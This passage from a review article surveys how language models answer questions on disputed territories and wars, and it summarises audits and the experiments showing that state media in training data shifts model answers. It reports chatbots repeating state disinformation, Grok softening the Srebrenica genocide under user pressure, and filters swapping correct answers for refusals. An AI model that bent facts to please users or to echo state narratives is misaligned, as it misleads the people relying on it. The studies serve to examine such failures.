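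Training data may also explain the difference. Ko's Chinese questions were in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, so a model that had learned from Taiwanese text could well favour Taiwan more in its Chinese answers, even if no one had tuned its English ones. Ozerov's comparison of traditional and simplified characters also suggests that script has this effect.

A larger study confirms that sovereignty divides the models more than other subjects do. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they agreed with statements about seven US-China issues. The paper's current version covers models from 2026. Each statement was paired with its opposite. For example, one pair was about whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability or to undermine it. If a model agrees with whatever it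 reads, its two scores cancel out.

On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the five American models averaged +0.82 on Taiwan and the five Chinese models averaged −0.68, a gap of 1.50. The gap was 1.08 on the South China Sea and only 0.14 on the role of the dollar. The American models were close to neutral on the South China Sea, at +0.14, so most of that gap comes from the Chinese models' pro-China leaning.

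Guey and colleagues, unlike Ko, found a large language effect. All 11 models moved towards China when asked in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 over the seven issues, about as much as the overall developer effect of 0.87. Questions in Portuguese, the language of neither country, moved them by only 0.12. Ko's choice of script may explain part of the disagreement. The questions also differ in kind. Whether an American promise would stabilise the region is a question of policy, and a person could answer it either way regardless of who they think controls Taiwan or has title to it.

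### Sandy Cay and the president's identity card

People also encounter territorial claims when they ask about something else. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, tests chatbots with false claims taken from the news. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, put ten such claims from pro-China sources, seven of them about Taiwan, to five Chinese chatbots. In English, the chatbots repeated the claim 40% of the time, gave no answer 20% and corrected it 40%. The 60% fail rate in the title includes both repeated claims and non-answers.

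One claim was that China had seized Sandy Cay, a reef near the Philippines, in April 2025. Chinese coast guards had planted a flag there, but Philippine officials and independent experts found no sign of a permanent presence. All five chatbots addressed sovereignty instead of control. In both English and Mandarin, they called the reef Chinese territory and left out the Philippine position. Four chatbots responded similarly to the false claim that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, holds a Chinese identity card. They replied that Taiwan is part of China, and Tencent's Yuanbao added that "there is no such thing as a 'Taiwanese President'". None of them claimed that he had the card.

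Nine of the ten Western chatbots called the flag-raising symbolic and gave both countries' positions. The tenth, Meta AI, repeated the false claim. NewsGuard tested the Western chatbots on only two of the ten claims, so there is no comparable Western figure for the 60%.

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report an audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026), a trade-press account of the same audit, adds that the Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5%. If failures consist only of repeated claims and non-answers, the Chinese chatbots would have repeated the claims about 29% of the time and the Western ones about 23.5%. Refusals would then account for about four fifths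 of the 29-point gap in failure rates.

In July 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested ten Western chatbots and DeepSeek. On claims about Taiwan, the chatbots gave false information 33% of the time in English and 38% in Mandarin. Pi, from the American company Inflection, refused in English to write a post spreading a false story about Taiwan's foreign minister. Given the same request in Mandarin, it replied that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

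The July 2026 figures also weaken Lin and Sadeghi's inference from the year before that Beijing's narratives were built into the Chinese chatbots' design. That inference was based on the chatbots doing almost equally badly in English and Mandarin. In July, DeepSeek repeated false claims in 6 of 20 English answers (30%) and 10 of 20 Mandarin answers (50%). The difference is only four answers, so neither audit settles whether the narratives are built in.

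### Korean and Japanese models on the islands their countries dispute

In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) tested whether models from countries other than China also favour their own state's claims, which China's disputes cannot show. They used small models built mainly for Korean, Japanese, Chinese and English, plus GPT-4. They separate model bias, where answers follow the model's main training language, from inference bias, where answers follow the language of the question. These correspond roughly to the developer effect and the language effect.

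The first test used 70 factual questions such as "What is your country's name?" The models' answers usually matched the language of the question rather than the developer's nationality. Asked in English, the Chinese model Qwen1.5 gave the American answer 56% of the time and the Chinese answer 9% of the time.

They then asked about four disputes, two of them over islands. South Korea controls the islets that it calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. Japan controls the Senkakus, which China calls the Diaoyu Islands. Each model answered 16 questions per dispute, in four languages and four formats, and people labelled the answers. This table counts the labels, with "neither" including refusals, balanced answers and irrelevant ones.

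| | Dokdo: Korea / Japan / neither | Senkakus: China / Japan / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Bllossom (South Korea) | 12 / 1 / 3 | 8 / 5 / 3 |
| Rakuten (Japan) | 9 / 0 / 7 | 5 / 5 / 6 |
| Qwen1.5 (China) | 9 / 2 / 5 | 7 / 6 / 3 |
| Llama 3 (US) | 10 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 7 / 3 |
| GPT-4 (US) | 6 / 0 / 10 | 2 / 4 / 10 |

Every model's answers favoured Korea over Dokdo. Kim and Kim describe the Japanese model as split, but none of its answers favoured Japan. The Korean model favoured Korea most often, but in only two more answers than Llama 3, which is little sign of national bias. Since South Korea controls the islets, the models may simply have been answering the question about control.

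That explanation fails for the Senkakus, where the language of the question mattered more than the model. Asked in English, the five models together chose Japan 11 times and China once. Asked in Chinese, they chose China 10 times and Japan 5 times.

Kim and Kim conclude that model bias is stronger on disputes than on plain facts, especially in the Korean and Chinese models. Their strongest example is the dispute over whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korea's heritage or China's. The Korean model favored Korea 10 times and China twice. But GPT-4 favored Korea 11 times and China once, which is hard to explain by its developer's nationality. The study has only 16 answers per dispute, from models that are now years old, so it is more useful as a design to repeat than as evidence about current models.

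### Crimea, Kashmir, the Kurils and the Aegean

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, cover the widest range of disputes outside China. They asked nine models (seven American, plus DeepSeek and the French Mistral-7B) to take a side on 24 issues, phrasing each question three ways.

Developer nationality predicted the results exactly on the South China Sea, where only DeepSeek's answers treated China's position as justified. It predicted very little in the other disputes. All nine models favored Greece over Türkiye on the Aegean islands. Eight gave Crimea to Ukraine, but Mistral named Russia in all three phrasings. Mistral still favored Ukraine on the war itself, so it may have interpreted "owns" in the question "Who owns Crimea?" as "controls". On the Kuril Islands, which Russia controls and Japan claims, the American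 models favored Japan. DeepSeek and Mistral favored Russia, but each switched sides in at least one phrasing.

Questions about Kashmir produced the least stable answers. Eight models favoured India over Pakistan on a majority of phrasings, but only GPT-4o did so on all three. Counting only each model's majority answer would make the results look like a firm consensus.

When Alali and colleagues translated the questions into the disputants' languages, the models tended to support the side whose language it was. The training text could well contribute to this. For example, Russian state media report 96–97% support for "reunification" in Crimea's referendum, while Ukrainian state media call the result an illegitimate annexation, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). But some of the effect may come from the translation. Alali and colleagues used machine translation, and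 their sample Russian question about the 2022 war asks roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict, while the Ukrainian version asks which side is justified. "Russia" is a natural answer to the Russian question, even from a model that would otherwise condemn the invasion.

None of these territorial tests included a model from India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine, Greece or Türkiye. The agreement on Kashmir and the Aegean therefore can't show whether an Indian model would back India more firmly or a Turkish one would back Türkiye. Neither Alali and colleagues nor Kim and Kim included Western Sahara, which Morocco mostly controls and an independence movement claims.

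Some developers outside the United States and China prepare their models for questions about disputed territory. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, includes instructions for writing training examples about sovereignty conflicts. The examples should be balanced and should also fairly represent "the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims". These aims can conflict when the other side also has a case, and only testing the finished models could show which aim prevailed.

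## What models say about wars

An answer about a war usually mixes facts with judgements. Russian troops killed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha in 2022, and a model that calls the massacre staged is factually wrong. Informed people disagree about whether NATO's expansion is partly to blame for the war, which is a matter of judgement. A model can show a leaning on either kind of question, but a tester can mark only the factual answers right or wrong without taking a side.

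### Seven questions about Ukraine

*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports an EU-funded audit by Policy Genome, a project Samokhodskyi founded. Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda narratives, once each in English, Ukrainian and Russian, for a total of 126 answers. The questions included whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, whether it hosted secret bioweapon labs, who shot down flight MH17 and who provoked the war.

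Alice, the Russian company Yandex's chatbot, endorsed Kremlin narratives in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English. In Ukrainian it mostly either endorsed those narratives or refused to answer, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews report, *Russia's war in Ukraine*. Ignorance doesn't explain the refusals, since when the tester asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, Alice produced a correct answer and then replaced it with a refusal. Li saw DeepSeek's app do the same with Taiwan, and in both cases the likely cause is a filter outside the model. Samokhodskyi calls this deliberate censorship. Someone had to set up any such filter, but one that blocks every mention of Bucha would produce the same result as one that targets true answers. Policy Genome's description of the method, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, is more careful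 and disclaims any attempt to prove intent or infer causes.

DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian. In Russian, 29% of its answers endorsed Kremlin wording, such as calling Ukraine's 2014 Maidan revolution a "coup", and another 14% were misleading. The four American chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) answered 86–95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright.

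With seven questions per language, 86% is six answers, 29% is two and 14% is one. If the seven were a random sample of Kremlin narratives, six endorsements would be consistent with a true rate from about 42% to almost 100%, and two with a rate from 4% to 71%. Alice's behavior probably does differ between languages, because six questions went from a refusal in English to an answer in Russian and none went the other way. If language made no difference, a split this uneven in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The same calculation for DeepSeek's two endorsements gives 50%. Policy Genome also asked each question only once, and *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which the same question about the war drew both accurate and false answers.

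Samokhodskyi also faults the American chatbots for "bothsidesism", or presenting clear facts as a matter of perspective, in 5–19% of cases. The main example is Grok's reply that who provoked the conflict "depends on one's perspective". Samokhodskyi argues that Russia's role as the aggressor is an established fact, documented by the European Court of Human Rights and UN investigations. This is a fair criticism of a model that is vague about who invaded whom, but "provoked" can also refer to what led up to the invasion, and a model can describe disagreement about that without getting any fact wrong. The question "Which country invaded the other in February 2022?" would have tested only the established fact.

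*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, a 2026 study, describes a clearer failure. A user asked Grok 4 to revise a summary of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre to present genocide as an open question among scholars. Grok retitled it "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moved the word "genocide" to a later section as one perspective among others. International courts have ruled that the massacre was genocide. Grok made these changes at the user's request, so they may reflect its willingness to please more than a leaning towards Serbia. The study found that user pressure was the main trigger of such failures in every model it tested.

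### One war in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, deals almost entirely in judgements. The study uses ten pairs of statements about the war, one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian in each pair. One pair, for example, assigns "substantial responsibility" for the war to NATO's expansion and to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Others concern sanctions, Western military aid and the fate of Crimea in a peace settlement. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 ratings. The measure is

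balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

on a scale from −100 to +100. A model that gave the pro-Russian statements 25 out of 100 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 70 would have a balance of −45. All three models are American, so the study measures a language effect and no developer effect.

| Language | Balance, average of three models |
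|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models sided with Ukraine on average in all 112 languages, though more strongly in some than in others. Most of the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian comes from the Ukrainian answers. When Chupilkin assigns each country the average score of its official languages, the mean over all countries is −47.9. The Ukrainian answers are 23 points from that mean, compared with 3 points for the Russian answers.

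Ukraine, Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland have the most pro-Ukrainian scores, while the Central African Republic, Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos are towards the other end. This ordering resembles real political divisions. The score correlates at 0.57 with the public's view of Russia in a Pew survey of 35 countries, at 0.38 with failing to support Ukraine in UN votes across 183 countries, and at −0.71 with aid to Ukraine as a share of GDP across 41 donors. Squaring these correlations shows that the score shares about 32%, 15% and 50% of its variation with the three measures, respectively.

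Chupilkin suggests that competing war propaganda spread into many languages and then into the training text, but did not trace any text. Poor language understanding could also account for part of the pattern. A model that understands a language poorly will rate opposite statements more alike, which moves the balance towards zero. Since every balance is negative, this looks like a shift towards Russia. Sango, Lao and Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, all have little text online. The official languages of the Central African Republic are Sango and French. If the country's score of −38.3 is the average of the two, French must score about −49, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the mean, and Sango alone would put the country at the Russian end of the list. Chupilkin also had the statements translated and checked automatically, which is least reliable in the same languages.

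The models' poor command of some languages is a weaker explanation for the correlation with aid, because most large donors are rich countries whose languages the models handle well. Adding plainly true and plainly false statements in each language would help separate the two explanations. If the ratings of these true and false statements also converged in Sango, the convergence would have nothing to do with Russia.

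A country at war is not necessarily safer with a model of its own. Kamińska and Klynina tested Google's Gemma 3 and three models adapted from it, two for Ukrainian (Lapa and the Bulgarian-made MamayLM) and one for Russian (Saiga). Each model had to divide 100% of probability between two opposed accounts of each of ten wartime narratives, such as the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people". In Russian, one of the Ukrainian versions gave the Kremlin's account the most probability, and Saiga gave it the least. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the mix of training text, the languages covered and the format of the prompt. Adapting a model mostly with Ukrainian text may do little to change what it writes in Russian.

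### Citing Russian media and agreeing with them

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, examined the sources chatbots cite rather than the opinions they express, and found that the language of the question had little effect. Its report *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% of the 300 answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, which include official channels, state media such as RT and sites with hidden links to the state. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each for Spanish and Italian, and 9 of 60 each for French and German.

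The wording of the question mattered more. Neutral questions led to Russian state sources 11% of the time, leading questions 18%, and requests for material to support a fixed view 24%. In one of those requests, a user claiming to be a journalist asked for a list of war crimes by Ukrainians.

These results don't contradict Chupilkin's. ISD left out Russian and Ukrainian, the two languages in which a difference would be most likely. Citations and stances also come from different parts of a chatbot. A search tool selects the pages, often the same ones whatever the language. In the ISD test, ChatGPT cited one English RT article, reposted on an Azerbaijani site, in answer to Italian, Spanish and German questions. The model then writes the answer, and its training affects how it interprets those pages. For example, GPT-4o used the same English document to support Vietnam's claim to the Spratly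 Islands when answering in Vietnamese and China's claim when answering in Chinese.

A citation therefore doesn't reveal which side the answer takes. A chatbot could cite Russia's foreign ministry to report a claim and then explain why it is false, or it could repeat the ministry's position from its training without citing anything. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard to put 30 English questions, based on 15 false Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives, to six American chatbots, and recorded both their answers and their citations. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time, although they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every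 chatbot corrected the error.

Bad sources may still do harm, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a claim than in those where it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or the hardest claims may have been those with few other sources available. It would take a different kind of study to find out whether anyone plants such pages for models to learn from. ISD found only two links to the Pravda network, the best-known suspect.

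### The charge that ChatGPT is West-centric

Samokhodskyi thinks American chatbots are too even-handed about the war. Baysha and Trofimov (2026) make the opposite complaint from Russia. In *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ* ("On the ideological biases of generative AI"), they analysed a report that ChatGPT wrote on the conflict since the Maidan protests of 2013–14. They argue that the report was black-and-white, missed important nuances and reproduced a negative image of Russia that was normal in Western politics long before chatbots existed. They expect this of a model trained on Western media, and are most worried that the text is presented as neutral and authoritative.

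One generated report can't establish a repeatable tendency, and a close reading depends a good deal on the reader. But larger studies support the descriptive part of the charge. The American models Chupilkin tested favoured Ukraine in every language, and all nine models in the audit by Alali and colleagues sided with Ukraine on the 2022 invasion. One of the nine was DeepSeek, a Chinese model, so Western developers can't be the whole explanation. All nine, seven of them American, also agreed that American foreign policy is imperialist, a view the US government does not share.

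Whether a model's negative portrayal of Russia is biased depends on the claim. A model that reports the invasion or the killings in Bucha as facts is accurate, even though those facts reflect badly on Russia. The charge of bias is stronger when a model presents one judgement about the causes of the war as the only reasonable one, or explains Ukrainian motives in detail and Russian ones in a phrase.

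Word counts can reveal such habits, but they point in different directions. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, a 2026 study of model forecasts, the models used "claims", a verb that signals doubt, for Russian statements 224 times. Yet variants of "despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" appear 30 times, while the reverse, that Ukraine holds despite Russian challenges, appears 6 times. All four models named Russia first in roughly 80% of cases or more. A Russian reader could object to the first pattern and a Ukrainian reader to the other two. Some of the imbalance reflects the war itself, since Russia was the attacking side.

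### The same act by a different country

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses invented events to separate a model's view of a country from its knowledge of what that country has done. Its 61 scenarios describe possible international crimes, such as an air strike on an apartment building or the recruitment of child soldiers. The researchers named one country as the attacker and another as the victim, then swapped the two and left every other word the same. Seven open-weight models classified the crime, rated its severity, defended the attacker or argued for the victim. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers in each pair and scored their differences from 0 to 3 on each of five points: loaded wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. The total runs from 0 (even treatment) to 15.

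Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the raw totals mean little. Abboud and colleagues therefore added control pairs, some of fictional countries and others of real countries at peace, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the control pairs. The extra difference ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for the smaller of Alibaba's two Qwen3.5 models.

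The researchers also counted which country came off better. This table combines all seven models.

| Pair | First country favoured | Second country favoured | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | 28 | 176 | 48 |
| Iran–Israel | 22 | 171 | 66 |
| China–United States | 48 | 154 | 64 |
| Israel–Palestine | 102 | 75 | 82 |

"Favoured" only means a model treated one country more gently than the other for the same act. In one scenario about child soldiers, Mistral Small discussed genocide when Azerbaijan was the attacker but not when Armenia was, which counts as favouring Armenia.

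The result for Russia and Ukraine supports Baysha and Trofimov's claim better than their own single report does, because the invented facts were identical. It doesn't support the idea that only Western models lean this way, since three of the seven models were Chinese and the table doesn't show their results separately. Some of the lean may also come from the judge, Claude. When the researchers hid the country names from it on a smaller sample, Iran's share of the decided cases rose from 13% to 36%, and China's share against the United States rose from 21% to 46%. Russia's rose less, from 18% to 28%.

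Developer nationality shows in the scenarios about China. Both Qwen models treated rival countries much less evenly when one of them was China, with differences of 1.63 and 2.43 points. The difference was at most 0.55 points for every other model, including MiniMax-M2.7, which is also Chinese. Part of Qwen's unevenness came from rejecting the premise for only one of the two countries, which the smaller model did in 22% of the tense pairs and the larger in 14%. Models outside the Qwen family did this in at most 2.8%.

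A model can reject a premise because of factual knowledge about a country rather than favour towards it. When a scenario had Saudi Arabia drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building, the larger Qwen model went straight to the legal analysis. When Yemen was the attacker, it first added a caveat about Yemen's actual armed forces, which reflects knowledge about which countries have an air force. Both Qwen models and MiniMax became more even-handed when told to accept the scenario as given, so using invented events had not fully removed the influence of their knowledge about the countries.

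Abboud and colleagues also tested whether models favour the user's country by adding a line such as "I'm a law student from Russia" to the prompt. Answers changed a lot, but most of the changes favoured neither country. Shifts towards the user's country outnumbered shifts away from it in all seven models, usually by a small margin. Only the larger Qwen model had a statistically significant net shift, with 21% towards the user's country and 9% away. For users who state their nationality in English, this is at most weak support for Ozerov's idea that models tailor political answers to the user's likely nationality.

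Salnikov and colleagues changed the labels on real history instead. For 109 events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, they wrote a neutral description and two national accounts. Models had to pick one account, call both misleading or call both equally correct. When the accounts had no labels, GPT-4o-mini chose the American one over the Soviet one 76% of the time. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, also favored the American account, choosing it 64% of the time. Its answers may differ from Alice's because it was judging Cold War events rather than Russia's current war, and in a structured test rather than through a consumer app with a filter. Models from the same country can also differ.

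The researchers then named the country behind each account, and finally swapped the names. For events between the United States and China, Llama 4 Maverick called both accounts misleading 26% of the time with correct labels and 76% with swapped labels. Qwen2.5's rate rose from 0% to 67%. Salnikov and colleagues suspect that the swapped labels confused the models, but the models may have been right, since an account that defends Beijing under the heading "USA" is misleading. Swapping names works better in invented scenarios, where either country could have taken the action.

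Salnikov and colleagues also asked the questions in Russian, French and Chinese, and describe the differences as marginal, though their results are more mixed. On the 14 events between the United States and China, switching from English to Chinese cut GPT-4o-mini's choices of the American account from 11 to 8 and GigaChat's from 10 to 7, but raised Qwen's from 4 to 7. A change of three events is too small to draw conclusions from, and the models did not all shift in the same direction.

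### Gaza

Developer nationality did not predict the models' answers when Alali and colleagues asked about Israel and the Palestinians. All nine models, including DeepSeek, answered that the Palestinian side is justified, that Palestinians are oppressed and that they are entitled to their land. Changing the prompt or language never reversed the answer on oppression. Some of the agreement comes from how the questions were worded. "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" presupposes that the land is theirs, and a model could answer yes to both this question and the reversed version, "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", without contradicting itself.

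In the *Poli-Bias* scenarios, Israel–Palestine was among the pairs that models treated least evenly, but neither side benefited reliably. Israel came off better in 102 comparisons and Palestine in 75, but when the researchers asked the judge only which side an answer favoured, Palestine came out ahead overall. A model can sympathise with the Palestinians in general without applying the law more harshly to Israel for the same act.

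Organisations with a stake in the conflict have run several of the other audits. Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews* (2025) reports a test by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama each evaluated statements 8,600 times, and the ADL found "concerning patterns" of bias against Jews and Israel in all four. The answers also changed when a prompt included an ethnically recognisable name. The statements ranged from Holocaust conspiracy theories to the Israel–Hamas war. Agreeing with a Holocaust conspiracy theory is an error whatever the scorer thinks of Israel, but the scorer has to decide whether agreeing with a criticism of how Israel fought in Gaza is a fair judgement, an unfair one or a statement of fact.

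In *Algorithmic Framing of Conflict*, Attia (2025) started from the opposite suspicion, that chatbots reinforce prejudice against Arabs. Attia gave Gemini and ChatGPT each prompt twice, once with the names of the parties and once without. If a chatbot refuses only the version that names Israel or Palestine, the names triggered the refusal. This design helps separate a company's caution about a subject from the way its model portrays the people involved.

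The user's location may matter too. Whitebox, an Israeli company that tracks how brands and countries appear in AI answers, sent ChatGPT the same prompts from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain about Israel's conduct in Gaza. Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* reports that the framing differed and attributes this to local sources, language and dominant narratives. To separate the effects of location and language, researchers could send one English question from all four countries and send the same question in four languages from one country.

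### The war with Iran

Audits of how models handle the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel mostly test factual accuracy. In April, NewsGuard tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, on ten false claims from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources, including one that typhus had broken out on the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*, the chatbot repeated the false claims in 10% of its English answers to neutral questions, 60% of those to questions that assumed the claims were true, and 80% of those to requests for social media posts spreading them. The overall rate was 50% in English and 57% in French, a difference of two answers with 30 prompts in each language. The rise from 10% to 80% is much larger and has little to do with national loyalty, since one would not expect a French chatbot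 to favour stories that embarrass the French navy.

In a trial that began in February, the British fact-checkers Full Fact found that models made errors with no clear political direction. Grok and a Gemini model accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Grok also described a fire near a Glasgow railway station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported similar errors during the previous year's fighting.

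Models also differ little when asked what will happen next. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, a March 2026 study, asked several models as the war unfolded whether Iran would retaliate or disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, among other questions. Most reasoned about strategy instead of repeating political rhetoric. The models organised their answers differently but generally reached similar conclusions. Forecasting doesn't require assigning blame, so a model could lean strongly towards one side and still make the same prediction as the others.

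The language of the question more clearly affected whether a model mentioned the war at all. The ADL compared English and Persian answers and found that several models left the current conflict out of the Persian ones. Asked in English whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war with Iran, Gemini referred to the 2026 war by name. Persian speakers often got outdated or hypothetical answers, possibly because the models had fewer recent texts to draw on in Persian. This difference needn't reflect a preference for either side, but it left Persian speakers, who had the most reason to ask about the war, with less information about it.

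## Experiments on training data and state media

To find out which training text produces a model's answers, researchers have to change the text and check whether the answers change. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this in one of the six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They argue that governments already influence what AI models write by controlling the media the models learn from. They concede that each study's results could have other explanations and rest their case on how well the six studies fit together.

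Most of the work concerns China, where the researchers could trace state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, regardless of who publishes it. They had 530,694 newspaper articles, some from commercial papers, that an earlier project had linked to scripts from the central government. They also had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users "Xi Jinping Thought".

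### Finding scripted news in the training text

Waight and colleagues first looked for this material in CulturaX, an open training set with about 189 million Chinese documents. It comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. To detect copying, they compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity is

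shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

If a web page has 400 sequences, an article has 100, and they share 40, the pair scores 40/√(400 × 100), or 0.2. The researchers counted scores of 0.2 or higher as matches. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Among those about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the text had spread to other pages, so a developer who blocked the official sites would still collect most of it.

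Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary by the same researchers, describes this material as 41 times more common than Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it counts state text copied anywhere on the web but only the Wikipedia text on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the state material was 12 times more common, which is still a large ratio given how much developers value Wikipedia.

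CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether commercial models had memorised the official phrasing. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a near copy as memorised. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The models completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages no more often.

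An obvious objection is that official phrases might be easy to guess, like the end of a proverb. The researchers checked this by calculating the entropy of each opening, a measure of how unpredictable its ending is:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of cases in which a particular ending follows, and the sum runs over all the endings found in a sample of web text. H is 0 if only one ending ever follows, as was the case for 44% of the ordinary phrases but only about 6% of the official ones. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess, and the models had very probably seen them in training. Memorisation doesn't show whether that exposure changes what a model writes about China.

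### Retraining Llama on scripted news

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o without Chinese state media, so Waight and colleagues instead added state media to Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta whose training data contained very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on 64,000 examples of scripted news and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then gave each copy the same short post-training in English, so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's answer.

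After only 6,400 examples, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if retraining had made no difference. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. Favourability also increased in a separate test in which GPT-4o rated each answer individually.

This result alone would be weak evidence, because almost any Chinese text might make a model more favorable to China. The researchers therefore trained two more copies on other Chinese text for comparison. This table summarizes each copy's answer to one question.

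| Text added | What it has in common with the scripted news | "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| Ordinary web pages | Language, length | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Other news from state-controlled papers | Language, length, year, broad topic | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | | No, China is a democratic country |

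Training on any of the three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the shift comes from training on Chinese text in general. Scripted news had a larger effect than the web pages, so Chinese text in general does not explain the whole shift. It also had a larger effect than the other newspaper articles, which shows that not all reporting from a controlled press shifts the answers as much.

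The second comparison controls only loosely for subject. The researchers matched articles on very broad topics, such as "local politics" or "business and finance", and they acknowledge that the two sets can still differ in subject. If scripted articles mention Xi Jinping or the party more often within the same topic, some of their extra effect could come from their subject matter rather than the script. Single answers are also noisy. When asked whether China's local elections are fair, even the original model said they were "to a certain extent", and the copy trained on web pages wrongly described a multi-party system.

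The researchers acknowledge that the experiment bears little resemblance to commercial training. Text from late in training has more influence on a model, and here the scripted news came last, just before the post-training. A commercial developer would mix it with trillions of other words. To save computing power, they also adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect was smaller when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Commercial models receive post-training in many languages, which could weaken the effect in the same way, although post-training can also introduce leanings of its own.

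Answers about China shifted much more than answers about other countries. The shift was strongest in Simplified Chinese, large in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with Simplified Chinese. Answers in English also shifted, but less. A commercial model that learned from the same kind of text should therefore favour China's government more in Chinese than in English.

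### From Chinese to 37 other languages

Waight and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 with questions such as whether a leader is a dictator or whether a parliament is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from the Chinese prompt. The assistants found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

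That second average combines questions about other subjects where most assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt with others where most preferred the answer to the English one. A possible explanation comes from a larger test with an LLM judge, in which several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

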